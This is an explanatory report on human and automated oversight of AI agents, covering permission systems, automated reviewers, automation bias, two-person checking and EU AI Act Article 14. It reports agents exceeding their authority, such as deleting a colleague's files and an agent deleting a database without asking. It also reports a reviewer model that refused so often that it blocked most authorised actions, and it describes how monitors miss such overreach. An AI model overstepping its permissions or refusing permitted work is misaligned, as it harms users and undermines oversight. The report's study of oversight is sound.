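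However, she still misses most of them. Asking less often saves a lot of time, but it improves safety only a little unless people also read the remaining requests much better than Anthropic's testers did.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that makes most approval requests unnecessary by keeping an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them at the end. While the agent works, YoloFS asks the user only about sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

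The final reviewer still has to pay attention. If the employee has to check 600 merged records at five in the afternoon, she may skim them just as she would have skimmed 600 approval requests. But she sees actual results instead of commands, and she can sort them to put the doubtful ones first.

### Narrower standing permissions

A standing permission also reduces requests, but it can allow far more than the user intended. Someone who clicks "always allow" when an agent wants to search a sales folder may also have allowed it to search the folder with her tax returns, because the permission applies to the search tool in every folder. According to Anthropic, half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a standing rule for commands. Many of these rules allow a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

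Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which lets users grant narrower permissions than an ordinary "always allow" button does. For example, when the agent first searches the sales folder, the user can allow all searches within that folder. Later searches there run without a request, but a search elsewhere triggers a new one. The 16 participants tried both ConLeash and the ordinary button. They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the button. With ConLeash, earlier permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so those actions ran without a request.

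The study shows that people will use narrow permissions when the software offers them. It doesn't report an unsafe approval rate, so it can't show whether people give better answers when the software asks again. Li and colleagues measured whether the software asks at the right moments. They replayed 50 real work sessions with 1,435 actions, of which 291 went beyond what the user had already allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of these, and ordinary "always allow" permissions detected none. Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped 6, but it looks for dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user has allowed before. The comparison therefore favours ConLeash, and so does the labelling, because it followed ConLeash's own definition of a boundary.

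The participants also had to write firm prohibitions, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 correctly, and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Most people in Yan's experiment avoided "never", but there the word covered a whole category of actions. A prohibition on one file or folder has fewer side effects and may be easier to commit to.

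Yan also proposes that software suggest a standing permission after several similar approvals, for the user to confirm. For example, after an employee has approved several messages to one colleague, the software could suggest letting the agent write to that colleague without asking. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may only show that the person was tired. The two views are compatible if the employee confirms the permission at a quiet moment, with a list of what it would have allowed in the past month.

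### Automated review

A company can have a second AI system approve or block each action instead of asking a person. Claude Code's reviewer is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. In the study with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline over long sessions.

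In Anthropic's earlier account, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and approved 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases of overreach, the true rate of wrong approvals could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

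Anthropic concludes that automated review is better than no review but arguably worse than careful approval of every action, and it recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also found that, among real sessions flagged by its safety software, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose their own mode and the sample excludes sessions that were never flagged.

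Other tests have been much less favourable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated reviewers of three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents worked on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions. They were not significantly more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one.

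These results differ from Anthropic's mainly because the testers' command was obviously dangerous, whereas many actions in Yang and colleagues' tasks were ordinary ones aimed at the wrong target. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but this isn't stated in the request. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

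Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, giving the limits on whose files or which part of the system the agent could change. Each reviewer judged the same recorded actions with and without it:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Unsafe approval rate, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Legitimate approval rate, original request | 58% | 90% | 71% |
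| Legitimate approval rate, limits stated | 98% | 97% | 98% |

Both rates improved for every reviewer, though the change in Codex's legitimate approval rate could be due to chance. Because only the statement changed, this is some of the clearest evidence that an explicit rule reduces errors. The three agents also proposed no unauthorised actions when they repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated. Without the statement, between 13 and 54 of each agent's tasks had ended with unauthorised changes.

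A more capable reviewer did not make up for the missing rule. Replacing the model behind Codex's or Qwen Code's reviewer with a stronger one did not reduce unsafe approvals. For Claude Code, unsafe approvals fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model returned a refusal whenever the software prompted it for a reasoned decision, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

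Reviewers still made some errors when the limits were stated. A command to cancel job 4172 doesn't show whose job it is, so a reviewer that reads only the command can't apply a rule about ownership. In a test with several models, reviewers approved 60% of unauthorised cancellations when they saw only the commands and 4% when they also saw what the agent had looked up. Codex's reviewer sometimes rated an action as poorly authorised but approved it anyway because the damage would be limited.

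Reviewers also do better when they can see what an action will change, as the tests of Caper showed. On one set of tasks, Wu and colleagues found that 19.7% ended in harm with no approval system. Systems that judged only the text did little better, at 14.8% to 18.8%.

Hossain and colleagues had similar success with the software that produces their summaries. It records which files an agent built from which others, and it can block an action by itself if the action would break the user's rule or the record is incomplete. The software reduced the share of attacks that led to an unauthorised effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for another. Each agent completed 4 fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The software worked well partly because it had a full record of the agent's steps. When the researchers removed part of the record, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to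 76.7%. The agents ran on small models, and no people took part.

These results support letting the software decide the clear cases and leaving the rest to the employee. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person only the actions for which the record is incomplete, with a note of what is missing. For the customer records, the software could block every email and refer a deletion to the employee only if it can't tell whether the customer still has an open order. She might then see ten requests in an afternoon instead of 300.

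The company would first have to write down the agent's limits, and it will probably leave something out. Yang and colleagues tested only complete and correct statements, which they took from the benchmark's own answers. If the company's rules limit which customers the agent may delete but don't cover merging their records, an automated reviewer may approve merging the two Mr Hendersons, just as the reviewers in the experiment approved deleting a colleague's files.

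## Naming who is responsible for errors

The company's page of rules names a person responsible for errors. But "responsible" can mean doing a task, checking it or answering for the result. Answering for a result involves explaining what went wrong, fixing it and accepting the consequences.

### Doing, checking and answering

Suppose the roster for the customer records has a line that reads "Deletions: agent". The agent deletes the records of a client who is in a legal dispute, and a month later the company's lawyer asks who decided to delete them. The employee who started the agent thought the database specialist was checking its deletions. The specialist thought the account manager was, and the account manager never saw the list. The agent can report what it did, but it can't compensate the client. The job looked covered because the roster assigned it to the agent, but nobody had to check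 the deletions or answer for them.

A fuller roster would have a column for each meaning:

| Job | Does it | Checks it | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number formats | Agent | Specialist, on a sample of 50 | Specialist |
| Merges | Agent | Employee, where first names differ | Employee |
| Deletions | Agent | Account manager, before they run | Account manager |

The record of roles in the simulated archaeology teams included who should check the work, but nobody had to answer for a wrong result. Naming someone as responsible for errors makes it clear who must explain a mistake, but it reduces errors only if it changes how that person works beforehand.

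### Whether accountability makes people check

In the 1990s, psychologists began using flight simulators to test how accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's decisions, affects automation bias. Skitka, in *Automation*, shows how large the bias can be. Eighty students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew it was imperfect. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their other instruments were always right.

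Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain these errors, since the students thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. The aid also improved their overall performance, from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89, so removing it would have been a poor solution.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, again in simulated flights. *Check the box!* (2023) reports that the bias fell when people were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for response speed or for the tracking task alone. A company that judges the employee by how many records she clears in an hour therefore shouldn't expect her to catch more of the agent's mistakes.

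The result was less clear with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

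Two smaller experiments suggest that accountability can change how people work with an automated partner. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated decision aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent but took longer.

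*Check the box!* comes closest to repeating the accountability experiments with a modern office task. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard that appeared to rate job applicants with AI. For each of two jobs, they chose the best five of ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

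One group received basic instructions. Another group also read that such systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law gives applicants the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. They also read that they therefore had to verify the ratings and were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

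| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The legal notice made people feel more responsible but did not significantly change how much they checked. The warning led to more checking. Neither significantly improved people's choices, but every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so there was little room to improve. People in experiments also tend to expect to be evaluated, so the group with basic instructions may have felt accountable too.

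The effect of holding people responsible may depend on what they have to justify. *Check the box!* cites earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome. However, in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, accountability for outcomes improved accuracy more than accountability for process. Forecasters learn over time whether they were right, while the employee may never hear about a wrong merge. Until she gets that feedback, asking her to explain how she checked is probably more useful than waiting for a customer to complain.

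None of these experiments had people supervise a current language model, so the size of any effect on the employee and her agent is unknown.

### When a second checker makes the first one relax

Having two people check the same merges may prevent fewer mistakes than a company would expect from engineering, where redundancy works very well. If two independent parts each fail one time in ten, they fail together only one time in a hundred. But two people who know about each other are not independent. Each may work less hard because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing.

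Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong merges, and a person checking alone catches 80 of them:

| Checkers | Share of errors each one catches | Errors that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 80% | 20 |
| Two people, independently | 80% | 4 |
| Two people who relax, independently | 60% | 16 |
| Two people who relax and overlook the same errors | 60% | 40 |

If the share of errors each person catches falls from 80% to 60%, adding a second checker doubles the work but catches only four more errors. If it falls to about 55%, the second checker adds nothing. The last row is an extreme case, but people do overlook some of the same errors, for example when both skim the end of a long list.

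Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), measured how much people relax when they share the job of checking an automated system. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, worked for 48 minutes in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. They monitored a system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and proposed what to do, while also doing two other tasks. They could verify each of the system's 144 diagnoses by clicking on two readings. Half the participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

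People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while people with a partner each checked 85, about 25% fewer. Each pair together covered an average of 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner fully checked, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had worked independently and as hard as people working alone, they would have covered about 137. The pairs did better at first, but their lead mostly disappeared as people working alone checked more and people with partners checked less.

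With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for pairs. Because the system never failed, the experiment measured checking rather than errors caught. Cymek measured how many failures people found in two later experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person.

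Another group also shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their individual performance. Each person checked about as much and found about as many failures as someone working alone, so the pairs now had an advantage. This is stronger evidence for naming who is responsible than the hiring experiment, because the two groups that shared the monitoring differed only in whether people expected individual feedback.

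People may also relax when a machine checks first. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 students, who looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have already inspected and marked, though the researchers had placed the marks in advance. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the task but left out five defects in the last quarter.

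Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched nearly all of each board, took about the same time and said they felt responsible for the task. The students with the robot seem to have looked less attentively. If the same thing happens with customer records, the company can't rely on the employee's screen time or her own account to tell whether she is really checking.

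The size of this effect is uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a test for only a drop in performance. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.07, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The two groups of students also signed up for separately advertised studies, one of which mentioned a robot, so they may have differed from the start. Only one group saw marks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of seeing 240 images with perfect marks.

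These studies suggest giving each checker her own results. The company could split the merges by surname, making the employee responsible for A to M and the specialist for the rest. If a merge needs two checks, the software could record both decisions before showing either person the other's, as when two radiologists read a mammogram independently. *Check the box!* also proposes planting errors and pointing them out when people overlook them. The company could plant ten wrong merges and tell each checker how many she caught, as long as it removes any that were missed before they reach the live records.

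### Blame without control

Naming a person as responsible can also be unfair if that person had little control over the automated system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame in such a case. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

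One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. The operators were responsible for the reactor but lacked the information they needed to protect it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. Such policies can make matters worse, because having a human in the process makes a flawed algorithm look safe and gives its makers and buyers someone else to blame. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that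 the planned oversight works.

The employee could easily end up in this position. Suppose the company makes her responsible for 600 merges and gives her two hours to approve them, or 12 seconds each. With the clearest request screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, people typically took 33 seconds to decide. At that rate, she would need five and a half hours. Even before approval fatigue sets in, she will have to approve most of the merges without a proper look, and she will be held responsible for every mistake.

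The usual reply is that the company should keep naming a responsible person but also give her authority, time and information. She would need to be able to refuse a merge without asking permission, have enough time to read the requests, and see which records the agent would combine. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets, as well as individual bias, turn careful checking into routine acceptance. If so, the manager who sets the two-hour limit should answer for the errors it causes.

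The same reasoning applies to permissions. In the PocketOS incident, the agent deleted the database without asking anyone, so no reviewer could have stopped it. The person named as responsible for such an error should be whoever sets the permissions on the agent's accounts.

This reply is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer unsafe requests when they had better information, and Cymek found that individual feedback helped people who had the means to check. Everyone in the hiring and control-room experiments could look up the underlying data and overrule the system, so those experiments don't show how accountability affects someone who lacks the time or authority to do so.

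### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions law. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. A system that tidies customer records would not ordinarily qualify.

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

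- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

These points cover information and authority, but the article doesn't mention how much time the person needs. A recruiter with a working override button and 12 seconds per applicant could still become a moral crumple zone.

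Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium camera matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, two people must confirm the match before anyone turns the visitor away. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

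The Act's introductory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by citing the serious consequences of a wrong match. It allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The word "separately" matters in light of Cymek's experiments, because the second person may look less carefully if she sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match. Recording both decisions would help only if somebody also told each person how often she was wrong, which Article 14 doesn't require.

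These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* are:

| Kind of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
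| Systems covered by the product laws listed in its Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

### Whether such duties reduce errors

There is no direct evidence that Article 14 changes error rates, and its enforcement can't provide any until the article applies. The hiring experiment in *Check the box!* comes close to testing two of the article's ideas, a notice of legal duty and a warning about errors, and neither significantly improved people's choices. Studies of two-person checking in high-risk industries have not shown that two people detect more errors than one.

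Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and that two people signed off each match, but not that the oversight works. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of their surgical checklist, yet deaths and complications changed little.

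An experiment could instead mix known false matches into the ones that staff review and count how many of the false matches staff confirm. To test the two-person rule, researchers could randomly assign staff to work alone, in pairs that receive only a joint score, or in pairs whose members each receive their own score. They would also need to count the correct matches that staff reject and measure how long each decision takes.
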